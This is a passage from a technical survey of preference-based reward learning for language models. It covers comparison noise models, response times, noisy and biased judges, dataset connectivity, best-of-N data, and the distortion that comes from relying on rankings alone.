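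Li and Yan's own algorithm has no exponential factor. It compares answers from its two most recent policies, so both sides of the comparison improve together. The drawback is that regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is T^0.52 for β = 0.1 and T^0.67 for β = 1. They conjecture that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. Their proof covers a fixed list of answers without prompts, which is a much simpler setting than a language model.

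### If choices do not follow the logistic curve

The logistic curve describes a judge who perceives each answer's reward with random noise and picks whichever seems better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this noise has to follow a Gumbel distribution. With normally distributed noise, the curve can have the same slope at zero and nearly the same shape for small gaps, but it flattens much faster. At a gap of 10, a logistic judge picks the worse answer once in 22,000 comparisons, and a judge with normal noise does so once in about 5 billion. With enough comparisons, a learner that wrongly assumes the logistic curve would estimate the second judge's gap at 22.

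Occasional slips have the opposite effect and make large gaps look smaller than they are. If a judge presses the wrong button 1% of the time, the better answer never wins more than 99% of comparisons. A learner using the logistic formula would then estimate even the largest gaps at no more than about 4.6.

For any other curve F, the Fisher information is F′(Δ)²/[F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ))]. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) allows such curves and includes constants for how hard it is to estimate rewards from them. The order of the answers depends much less on the choice of curve, because the better answer wins more than half the time under any curve that rises through 50% at a gap of zero. A ladder still works if the judge can tell neighbouring answers apart reasonably well, but the sum of its steps may be on the wrong scale.

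Wu and colleagues also cover judges whose choices don't come from rewards. The learner estimates win probabilities directly and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat, after allowing for the penalty. For a fixed set of comparisons at η = 1, the part of the bound that depends on η is 95,000, compared with 120 when choices come from rewards, although the two bounds measure error differently.

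### Measuring how long the judge takes

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can reveal the size of a preference even when the choices reveal little about it. The model in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the better answer at a speed equal to the reward gap. The judge chooses when the walk reaches one of two limits. The resulting choices follow the logistic curve exactly. The judge almost always chooses the better answer at a gap of either 5 or 10, but takes half as long on average at a gap of 10. If the model were exactly right, measuring a gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 2,000 timed comparisons, instead of 2.2 million untimed ones.

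Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that for linear rewards, using response times makes the error grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the rewards. In simulations based on three real datasets, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found that a learner picked the wrong option less often when it used response times. Both results are about decision time, but a judge comparing two long chatbot answers spends much of the time reading, which could easily obscure the differences in decision time that the learner needs.

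## What do mistaken and biased answers cost?

Wrong answers do little harm if the mistakes are independent, because most of them cancel out. If the mistakes lean in the same direction, collecting more answers only makes the learner more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Asking again

Suppose a judge picks the worse option with probability p, independently each time. The learner asks the same question T times and takes the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most exp(−T(1 − 2p)²/2). To bring this down to δ, it is enough to collect

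T = 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2p)²

answers. For δ = 1%, the formula gives these numbers, next to the smallest that actually work:

| Judge is wrong | Answers by the formula | Answers actually needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% of the time | 37 | 19 |
| 45% of the time | 922 | about 540 |

The quantity 1 − 2p is the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one. It is 50 percentage points in the first row and 10 in the second, and the formula requires 25 times as many answers when this difference is one-fifth as large. Increasing certainty by cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of answers.

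A learner that sorts items needs all its comparisons to be right. The Ford–Johnson algorithm sorts 100 items with at most 534 comparisons, so to keep the chance of any mistake to 1%, each comparison can be wrong only once in 53,400 times. At p = 0.25, the formula gives 88 repeats of each comparison, or about 47,000 answers in total.

### When the judge repeats the mistake

In Hopkins and colleagues' model, a judge errs at random across different questions but always answers a given question the same way, so repeating a question provides no new information.

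Asking more people helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose one question in ten misleads everyone, and on the rest each person independently errs one time in six. A single answer is wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote of a thousand people is still wrong on 10% of the questions.

If errors are independent across pairs, the learner can check a fixed answer by asking about other pairs. Suppose A is ten places above B in the true order, and the learner already knows which nine items lie between them. A should beat all nine, and all nine should beat B. Together with the direct comparison, that makes 19 comparisons whose correct answers would all reverse if A and B swapped places. If each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority of the 19 is wrong only 0.9% of the time.

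This doesn't work for neighbours in the ranking, because no items lie between them and every other item gives the same evidence about both. Only the answer from comparing them directly is useful, so the learner has a 25% chance of getting their order wrong, and no further question can reduce that chance.

Braverman and Mossel proved in 2008 that a learner can still get close to the true order of n items when some answers are wrong. Hopkins and colleagues report that Braverman and Mossel's algorithm uses on the order of n log n comparisons. In the order that contradicts the fewest answers, items are very unlikely to be more than a constant multiple of log n places from their true positions.

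### Sorting first and labelling second

An approximate order is often good enough to separate acceptable items from unacceptable ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2017), use comparisons for the order and labels only for the cut-off:

1. Sort a sample with Quicksort, which compares every item with one chosen item, splits the list accordingly and does the same on each side.
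2. Cut the sorted list into groups so small that misjudging a whole group uses up only half the permitted error.
3. Ask for the labels of a few random items in the middle group. If most are acceptable, look lower in the list for the cut-off, and otherwise look higher.
4. Repeat until one group is left. Label everything above it acceptable and everything below it unacceptable.

The learner passes these labels to a standard active learning algorithm, which identifies where its predictions are still uncertain and draws the next sample from that region.

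For a linear boundary with d features and a well-behaved distribution, the number of questions grows as follows. The bounds omit logarithmic factors, and the second row's bound for labels alone also omits a problem-dependent factor.

| Errors in the labels | Labels alone | Labels, with comparisons | Labels plus comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate stays clearly below 50% | d | constant | d |
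| Error rate rises steadily to 50% at the cut-off | d/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² + d |

In the first row, comparisons replace nearly all the labels but don't reduce the total number of queries. In the second row, they reduce both the number of labels and the total. For example, with ten features and a permitted error of 1%, the learner in the second row needs roughly 10,000 labels and about as many comparisons, instead of 100,000 labels.

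The learner cannot remove the 1/ε² dependence by adding more comparisons, because only labels can locate the cut-off, and labels near it are almost as likely to be wrong as right.

The method is also very sensitive to errors in the order. Suppose the comparisons scramble a stretch containing 20% of the items, mixing acceptable and unacceptable ones evenly. Two random items both come from this stretch 4% of the time. Half of those pairs contain one item of each kind, and half of these mixed pairs are in the wrong order, so only 1% of all pairs are wrong. Yet any cut-off within the stretch misjudges 10% of the items. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, if a share ν′ of random pairs puts an unacceptable item above an acceptable one, even the best cut-off can misjudge a share √ν′ of the items.

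To guarantee an error of at most 1%, there can therefore be only one such pair in 10,000. People aren't nearly that accurate. In the easiest of the Mechanical Turk tasks, judging the areas of circles, they got 6% of comparisons wrong, although only mistakes across the cut-off count here. The bound is for the worst case, in which the mistakes combine to do the most damage. Independent mistakes do much less damage, as the 19 answers about A and B showed.

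### A learner that almost never errs

Hopkins and colleagues adapt the abstaining learner to a judge who sometimes errs. With high probability, it still makes no mistakes and abstains on at most a fraction ε of the points. The learner sorts a sample with a version of Braverman and Mossel's method and keeps only points far enough apart in the order that their comparisons are almost certainly right. It then applies Kane and colleagues' inference procedure to those points.

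If every answer is right with a probability of at least ½ + λ, the number of questions grows no faster than

(k/λ¹⁰) × log(1/ε),

where k is the inference dimension and the formula leaves out factors for the permitted chances of failure. The logarithm of 1/ε survives, so half-planes still need few questions as the accuracy rises. But 1/λ¹⁰ is about a million when 25% of answers are wrong and ten trillion when 45% are. Repeating independent answers costs only a multiple of 1/λ², which is 16 and 400. The tenth power comes from an upper bound and may well be an artefact of the proof, but as it stands the guarantee is of little practical use for judges who often err.

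For points spread evenly around a circle, no finite number of labels alone can give this guarantee, even if every label is correct.

The result also assumes that the error rate stays below a fixed bound even when two answers have nearly equal rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing the better answer approaches one half as the reward gap shrinks, and the amount above one half shrinks in proportion to the gap. Hopkins and colleagues prove that when both labels and comparisons are noisy in this way, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε questions even in two dimensions. Comparisons then no longer reduce the number of questions exponentially, but they still let the learner avoid mistakes.

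### Preferences that contradict each other

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every ranking of the three contradicts at least one answer, so the learner has no true order to recover. In *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, Ailon (2012) instead seeks a ranking that contradicts as few answers as possible. Each pair has one fixed answer, and the learner must use a query to see it.

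Finding the best ranking, the one that contradicts the fewest answers, is NP-hard even for a learner that has seen every answer. Ailon's algorithm instead finds a ranking that contradicts at most 1 + ε times as many answers as the best one, using O(ε⁻⁶ n log⁵ n) answers on average. It starts with Quicksort, which comes within a constant factor of the fewest contradictions. Then it tries moving single items, and checks each move by comparing the item with a random sample of those it would pass. It splits the list in two and repeats this within each half, until it reaches blocks in which the answers are so inconsistent that no ranking fits them well. A random sample of pairs is enough inside such a block, because even the best ranking contradicts many answers there and a few more make little difference.

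Random pairs from the whole list work badly when the judge is nearly consistent. The learner may need on the order of n² pairs, as with a perfect judge.

The number of comparisons in Ailon's bound grows much more slowly than n², but it includes a factor of ε⁻⁶, which is a million for ε = 0.1. Even ignoring the unknown constant, the bound falls below the number of all possible pairs only for lists of tens of trillions of items. For any list that people could judge, the theorem therefore guarantees no improvement over asking about every pair. It still shows that inconsistent answers don't, in principle, force the learner to ask n² questions.

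### Margin and connectivity

Developers usually fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, without choosing each question based on the last answer. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of the set that limit how accurate the model can be.

The margin is the true reward gap between two answers. The model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating that gap is smaller than the gap itself.

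The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. For any two candidate reward functions, we can divide how much they disagree about the pairs in the data by how much they disagree about the test answers. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio among all the candidates. If it is near zero, two functions can fit the data almost equally well and still rank the test answers very differently.

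For any threshold k, the model's accuracy is at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of k or more) − D × C/(k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant and C measures how flexible the reward model is. C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

Suppose there are 100 answers to one prompt, 50 short and 50 long, all of similar quality. The developer collects 10,000 comparisons from a judge, but only ten of them pair a short answer with a long one.

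The standard error of an estimated reward gap is about 0.2 within a group. It is about 0.65 between the groups, because only ten comparisons are mixed pairs, which place the 50 long answers relative to the short ones. If a long answer is 0.5 better than a short one, the model gets their order wrong about 22% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the same gap within a group. Another 10,000 comparisons within the groups would barely reduce the error between them, but switching 990 of the existing comparisons to mixed pairs would bring it down to about 0.2.

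For a plain list like this one, connectivity is the same as the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut a network in two. Here it is about 500 times lower than it would be if the comparisons were spread evenly over all pairs. Poor connectivity also makes bias more harmful. If one annotator who prefers long answers happens to judge all ten mixed pairs, that preference determines how the two groups rank.

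Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model as the judge:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

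SHP beats the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But there are only four datasets, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test. PKU-SafeRLHF also does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

### What best-of-N data does to both

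Developers often build their pairs by best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst answer or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that raising N increases the margins but can reduce connectivity.

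They first study a simplified version, in which the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the language model. With unlimited data, the fitted reward then ranks all answers correctly, and its margins grow in proportion to N. If no single answer is common, the margin between two answers is close to

(N − 1) × ln(F/F′),

where F and F′ are the shares of the model's answers that score no higher than each of the two. For answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles, this gives 0.4 when N is 2 and 6.1 when N is 16. The true quality of the two answers is the same in both cases. The size of a fitted reward gap therefore depends partly on how the developer built the pairs.

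A large N leaves few comparisons among mediocre answers. With N = 2, both answers in a pair are below the median a quarter of the time. With N = 16 and a random rejected answer, this happens only when all 16 are below the median, or once in 65,536 prompts. As N grows, if the rejected answer is random, nearly every comparison includes one of the very best answers. Those answers still link all the others, so connectivity need not fall to zero. If the rejected answer is instead the worst of the N, nearly all comparisons are between the two extremes.

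In simulations, a larger N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model as the judge, N = 16 reached the same accuracy with 2,048 pairs as N = 2 did with 8,192, and a smaller N was never more accurate than a larger one.

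Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers who are short of human judgements should choose a larger N. This holds only if picking the best of 16 answers counts as one judgement, which may be reasonable for pictures a person can compare at a glance, but not for long texts. They say picking the best of N takes at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knock-out tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. With N = 16, that is 15 comparisons per prompt, or about 30,700 for the 2,048 pairs, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs need.

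The developer can also change which answers the language model produces. The margin between two answers grows faster with N if more of the model's answers fall between them in quality. For safety data, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, including more low-scoring answers helped, while adding more high-scoring ones clearly reduced accuracy.

### More data, same error

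More comparisons reduce random error, but they don't correct a judge's systematic bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* addresses a common case, in which the biased judge is an AI.

A 2026 framework combines a small set of human comparisons with a much larger set from an AI judge, whose preferences may differ from people's. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 45% of the time and the AI prefers it 60% of the time. A million AI comparisons give a very precise estimate of 60%, which wrongly makes A the preferred answer. An estimate from a hundred human comparisons has a standard error of five percentage points and will almost always be closer to the true 45%.

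A wrong assumption about how judges choose has a similar effect. Pukdee and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to simulated judges who followed it and to others who didn't. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for judges who followed the model and 6.6 for those who didn't. Most of the remaining error for the second group comes from the model, so more data can't remove it.

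### Bias in only some contexts

A judge may be reliable on most topics and biased on a few. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, models this with a share α of "hard" contexts, which could be prompts on certain subjects. The learner is in one of two worlds, whose reward functions differ only on the hard contexts. On those contexts, the judge picks the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. On all other contexts, the judge picks either action with equal probability. A learner that follows the best policy for the wrong world loses γ in reward on average.

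According to the abstract, a learner needs "exponentially many samples", exp(nαε²), to tell the two worlds apart. But Gaikwad also uses n for the number of queries, so this expression can't be the number of queries needed. The theorem itself is different. After n queries, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε), or about 8ε² for small ε.

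This is a lower limit on the loss, and it shrinks exponentially as n grows. The exponential is therefore good news for the learner. For a target loss of η, solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(γ/4η)/(ακ), or about ln(γ/4η)/(8αε²).

With 5% hard contexts, ε = 0.1 and a target loss of 1% of γ, that is about 800 queries.

Gaikwad contrasts this supposed barrier with a learner that has a "calibration oracle", which reveals whether a context is hard. That learner needs at most ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries, or about 4,600 in the same example. This upper bound is larger than the lower bound that supposedly makes the problem impossible without the oracle. Both are of order 1/(αε²), apart from the logarithm, and Gaikwad notes that they match up to constants. The proof of the lower bound doesn't rely on the learner's not knowing which contexts are hard, so the bound applies with or without the oracle.

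Both numbers count contexts drawn, not questions asked. Of the 4,600 contexts, only about 230 are hard, and the learner with the oracle asks the judge only about those. The repetition formula gives the same 230 for a judge who is wrong 40% of the time. A learner without the oracle could pool the answers from all contexts, if the same choice is at stake in every hard one. The coin tosses would then obscure much of the signal, and the learner would need about 1/(α²ε²) questions up to a logarithmic factor, or 92,000 here. Recognising the hard contexts therefore cuts the number of questions by a factor of 400, which is a large reduction but not an exponential one.

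A more important flaw in the feedback rule is that the learner can see the same answers in two worlds with different best actions. Suppose the only two actions are to hedge and to assert. In the first world, hedging is better, and the judge picks it 60% of the time. In the second, asserting is better, but the judge picks it only 40% of the time, so it still picks hedging 60% of the time. This problem is unavoidable with two actions, because γ is above zero only if the best action differs between the worlds.

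Under this reading, the model implies a much worse result than the theorem states, because the two worlds can't be distinguished with any number of comparisons. The oracle doesn't help, since it shows where the judge is unreliable but not in which direction. The formulas work if the judge instead leans towards the better action in both worlds. The answers are then noisy and rare but not misleading, so simply repeating comparisons is enough to distinguish the worlds. Neither reading implies that an exponential number of comparisons is needed.

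In the bleak case, the learner lacks outside evidence about the judge. With verified answers to about 230 hard questions, it can tell with 99% confidence whether the judge is right 60% or 40% of the time. If the figure is 40%, the learner can reverse the judge's answers on hard contexts. This requires that the bias be the same on all of them and that someone can verify the answers.

It also has to find the hard contexts. Gaikwad suggests flagging contexts where a preference model fits audited answers badly or two separately trained models disagree. Suppose such a detector catches 90% of the hard contexts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 5% of contexts are hard, 68% of the flags are false alarms. If the judge is usually right outside the hard contexts, reversing every flagged answer would introduce more errors than it corrected.

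## What can comparisons never reveal, however many are collected?

Unlimited comparisons from a perfect judge are enough to find the best answer to every prompt, but they may not be enough to tell which of two systems is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. System A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units. System B has better spelling and style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 units per prompt. B wins two of the three comparisons, yet A is better by 99.6 units in total.

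More comparisons of the same kind can't show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum's proof uses two systems that differ on two prompts, with each system better on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers give identical comparisons, so any algorithm picks the same system for both, and one developer gets the system they consider worse.

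Whitfill and Slocum also show that if a developer's preferences between whole systems obey the usual axioms of expected utility, they determine every reward except for a constant added to each prompt and one positive factor shared by all prompts. Neither affects which system is best, so these preferences are enough to identify it. Noiseless comparisons of answers leave each prompt's rewards on a separate, unknown scale, and the relative sizes of those scales affect which system is best.

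This wouldn't matter for a system that could give the best answer to every prompt, since it would never have to trade one improvement for another. Real training involves such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although it fell overall.

### Three questions and three strategies

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) models where these trade-offs come from. In the paper's model, a language model learns m strategies during pretraining, such as answering a maths problem directly or backtracking to check each step. Later training changes only which strategy it uses on which question. The language model sorts questions into internal categories and assigns each category a strategy or a random mix of strategies. There are far more questions than categories, so questions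 that call for different strategies end up in the same category. This simplification is based on evidence that later training mostly reinforces abilities a language model already has.

In their smallest example, the system can't tell three questions apart and has to use one strategy for all of them. These utilities (scores on the target objective) fit the example:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Ranking points |
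| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

On each question, the best strategy gets two ranking points, the middle one gets one and the worst gets none. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. RLHF's fitted rewards put the strategies in the same order as their Borda points, so RLHF picks A. But C has the highest total utility, even though it doesn't come first on any question.

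Counting the comparisons differently can't fix this. If C's utilities were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, all three rankings would stay the same, so the learner would receive the same comparisons, but C's total would be only 0.9 and A would be the right choice.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking is a compromise like C, making answers longer than necessary on easy problems but preventing failures on hard ones. They collected pairs of correct answers to maths and reasoning problems, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the judge. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. This shows that a judge can prefer direct answers when both are correct, although this one was an AI model. They didn't measure whether backtracking has the higher total utility.

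### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

A method's distortion is the best achievable utility divided by the utility the method achieves from rankings alone. Zhao and colleagues treat questions as voters and strategies as candidates, and prove that the worst-case distortion is at least of order √m for m strategies. This is true even if the learner can compare any two strategies on any question, any number of times, with a judge who never errs. The bound holds for every pretrained model and training algorithm, provided that questions far outnumber strategies and categories.

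The proof constructs an objective that defeats the learner. With 100 strategies, it goes roughly like this:

1. Split the questions into ten equal groups, so that every category contains about as many questions from each group. A random split nearly achieves this.
2. Let the questions in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, those in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. The remaining strategies follow in a fixed order.
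3. The learner sees these rankings and assigns strategies to categories. In any category, it must use at least one of the first ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. Say this is strategy 7.
4. Now choose the utilities. In this category, questions in group 7 give strategy 7 a utility of almost 1 and the others almost 0. All other questions give every strategy about 0.01, with tiny differences that produce the required order.

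The learner's average utility in this category is at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Using strategy 7 every time would have achieved 0.109, nearly six times as much. The learner couldn't have identified strategy 7 as the better choice from the rankings, since they would be the same if any other group had the strong preference.

The theorem is about the worst objective for each system, and ordinary objectives may be much kinder. It also depends on the system's limited capacity. In full, the bound is of the order of the smaller of √m and

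|Q| / (√(|Q| × (log |Φ| + |Z|)) + |Z|),

where |Q| is the number of questions, |Z| is the number of categories and |Φ| is the number of ways in which the system can learn to sort questions. If it can sort them in any way at all, the bound disappears. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log |Φ| of at most 11 billion. Ignoring constants and |Z|, a bound of 10 is then certain only with about a trillion questions. That may be less demanding than it sounds, because Zhao and colleagues count every rewording as a separate question.

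### Can noise supply the missing scale?

Under the logistic Bradley–Terry model, a judge's errors reveal the size of each utility gap, which is how Wang and colleagues learn rewards without any ratings. Zhao and colleagues reply with another noise model, in which the judge picks A over B with probability

u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)).

They prove that a learner can then still lose a factor of order m, even if it knows every choice probability exactly.

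Both are Bradley–Terry models, because in both the odds equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each answer. Zhao and colleagues take those numbers to be the utilities themselves. The logistic version takes them to be e^(βu), where β sets how closely choices follow utility. The logarithm of the odds is therefore

- β × (u(A) − u(B)) in the logistic version, and
- ln u(A) − ln u(B) in the version with linear scores.

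Suppose a judge picks A 75% of the time on each of two questions. In the logistic version with β = 1, A is 1.1 units better on both. With linear scores, A is worth three times as much as B on both, so the utilities could be 3 and 1 on one question and 300 and 100 on the other. Multiplying all the utilities on a question by 100 doesn't change its choice probabilities. After the learner has chosen, the proof scales the utilities so that the questions in the neglected group are valuable and all the others are nearly worthless.

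The positive result therefore depends on the log-odds being the same multiple, β, of the utility difference on every question. If the learner knows β, it can recover the utility differences. Even without knowing β, it can find the best system, because a common factor doesn't change which total is highest. But if β varies between questions in an unknown way, logistic noise has the same problem as linear scores. A win rate of 75% could mean a utility difference of 1.1 on a question where β is 1, or 11 where β is 0.1.

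More comparisons of answers to the same question can't show which version is right, because any choice probabilities that fit one version also fit the other. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) points out that most training methods, including DPO, assume the curve is known.

Whitfill and Slocum give a good reason to doubt that β is constant. Judges nearly always reject an answer with an obvious spelling error and nearly always reject dangerous medical advice, so the logistic formula would give similar gaps for both. Large gaps also take very many comparisons to measure, and most datasets contain only one comparison per pair. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but only if the noise is similar too. Liu and colleagues add that β can differ between annotators.

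### Asking what an improvement is worth

Money provides a single scale for all questions. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts to put the labellers on a common scale.

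Replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures was labelled as an improvement of 6.34 on this scale. A more formal and informative explanation of the nuclear family was labelled as an improvement of 0.13. The labellers said that giving an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than making an ordinary comparison.

Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO so that the reward gap for each pair must match the stated amount. They prove that reward-based training on such amounts finds the best system if every pair has an amount and a dollar is worth the same on every prompt.

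Their most direct test used two systems that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which whole system they preferred. Training on amounts favoured the system labellers preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts was correct 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with ties counted as correct for both.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on their data:

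| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As intended, the amounts shifted the model's improvement from style to substance. But neither model does much better than chance on the first measure, and the results have no error bars. In a simulation with a reward model as the judge, training on exact reward gaps produced an average reward 50% higher than DPO's. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The amounts people give are much noisier than those gaps.

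Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence against the model, which describes how repeated judgements of one pair vary and allows almost any distribution of gaps between different pairs.

### When raters disagree

The losses so far arise even if everyone has the same preferences. Disagreement adds another. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study raters who each have their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and follow the logistic model with the same β. Each rater makes one comparison, and the learner looks for the answer with the highest average utility. With many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

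(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. Unlimited data doesn't lower it, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that choosing the pairs adaptively doesn't either.

Suppose that β = 5 and that 20% of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks A over another answer 99.3% of the time and the majority does so 37.8% of the time, which averages to 50%. Everyone is indifferent between the remaining answers, so those comparisons also split evenly. The learner therefore can't find A from the comparisons, although A's average utility is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08.

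The learner needs an average of utilities but observes an average of win rates. For small gaps, the logistic curve is nearly straight and the two averages nearly agree, which is why the bound approaches 1 as β falls. The curve flattens for large gaps, so the minority's strong preference adds too little to A's win rate. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds the same effect in RLHF with linear utilities and normally distributed features. Under these assumptions, RLHF recovers an average of the raters' utilities that gives less weight to raters with strong preferences.

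Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. The proof replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line bound. For any two answers x and y,

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ β × [u(x)/4 − ℓ × u(y)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality also holds for averages over raters. If x is drawn from the NLHF policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility, the left-hand side is at least 0 on average. NLHF therefore achieves at least 4ℓ times the best possible utility, so its distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound.

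RLHF does worse. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β when the policy may choose any answer, and it can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to the reference model. In the exponential example, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order wrong for the two other answers that the system has to choose between.

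If each rater answered the same questions many times and the learner kept track of who gave which answers, it could estimate each rater's utilities separately and avoid the loss. RLHF and NLHF pool all the answers, so the lower bound still applies to them.

Response times can help even when every rater is anonymous and answers once. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the random-walk model of decisions, in which people decide faster when the utility gap between the options is larger. The method counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time. On average, the product equals that rater's utility gap, so the learner can average over raters without distortion. This requires all raters to have the same decision threshold. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated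 data and on choices between payments at different dates, because standard preference datasets don't record response times.

Developers can also give different groups different answers. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm learns one policy that matches the optimal distortion bound for every group in a list, even if the groups overlap. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the policy may give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with this algorithm and 1.28 with NLHF.

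### Adding a few ratings

A small number of ratings can supply much of the missing scale. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, study voters who have already ranked m candidates. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the voters are questions and the candidates are strategies. For each question, the method does the following:

1. Ask for a rating of the top-ranked strategy.
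2. Search down the ranking by halving to find the last strategy worth at least a tenth of the top one. Do the same for a hundredth and a thousandth.
3. Round each strategy's value down to the nearest of these levels, and count anything below a thousandth as zero.

The learner then adds up these rough values over all questions and picks the strategy with the highest total. For 10,000 strategies, this takes about 43 ratings per question and guarantees a distortion of at most 20. In general, k levels guarantee a distortion of at most 2m^(1/(k+1)). Order log² m ratings per question are enough to keep the distortion below a constant. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that a deterministic method needs at least order log m ratings per question to do this.

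Zhao and colleagues call cardinal data perhaps the most promising workaround. But at 43 ratings per question, a million questions would need 43 million ratings, unless a random sample of questions is enough to estimate the totals.

The ratings can all be off by a constant factor, which worsens the guarantee only by a constant, but they must mean the same thing on every question. A judge who gives the best answer to each question 10 out of 10 tells the learner nothing about which question matters more. The same applies to graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on these grades, and the models predict held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time.

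Asking whether one answer is at least three times as good as another doesn't provide a common scale either, because the reply depends only on a ratio within one question, as with linear scores. Amanatidis and colleagues can replace ratings with these ratio comparisons only by assuming that each voter's values add up to 1.

Coarser feedback is enough for some tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, which can work when success is close to yes-or-no.

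### Comparing gambles

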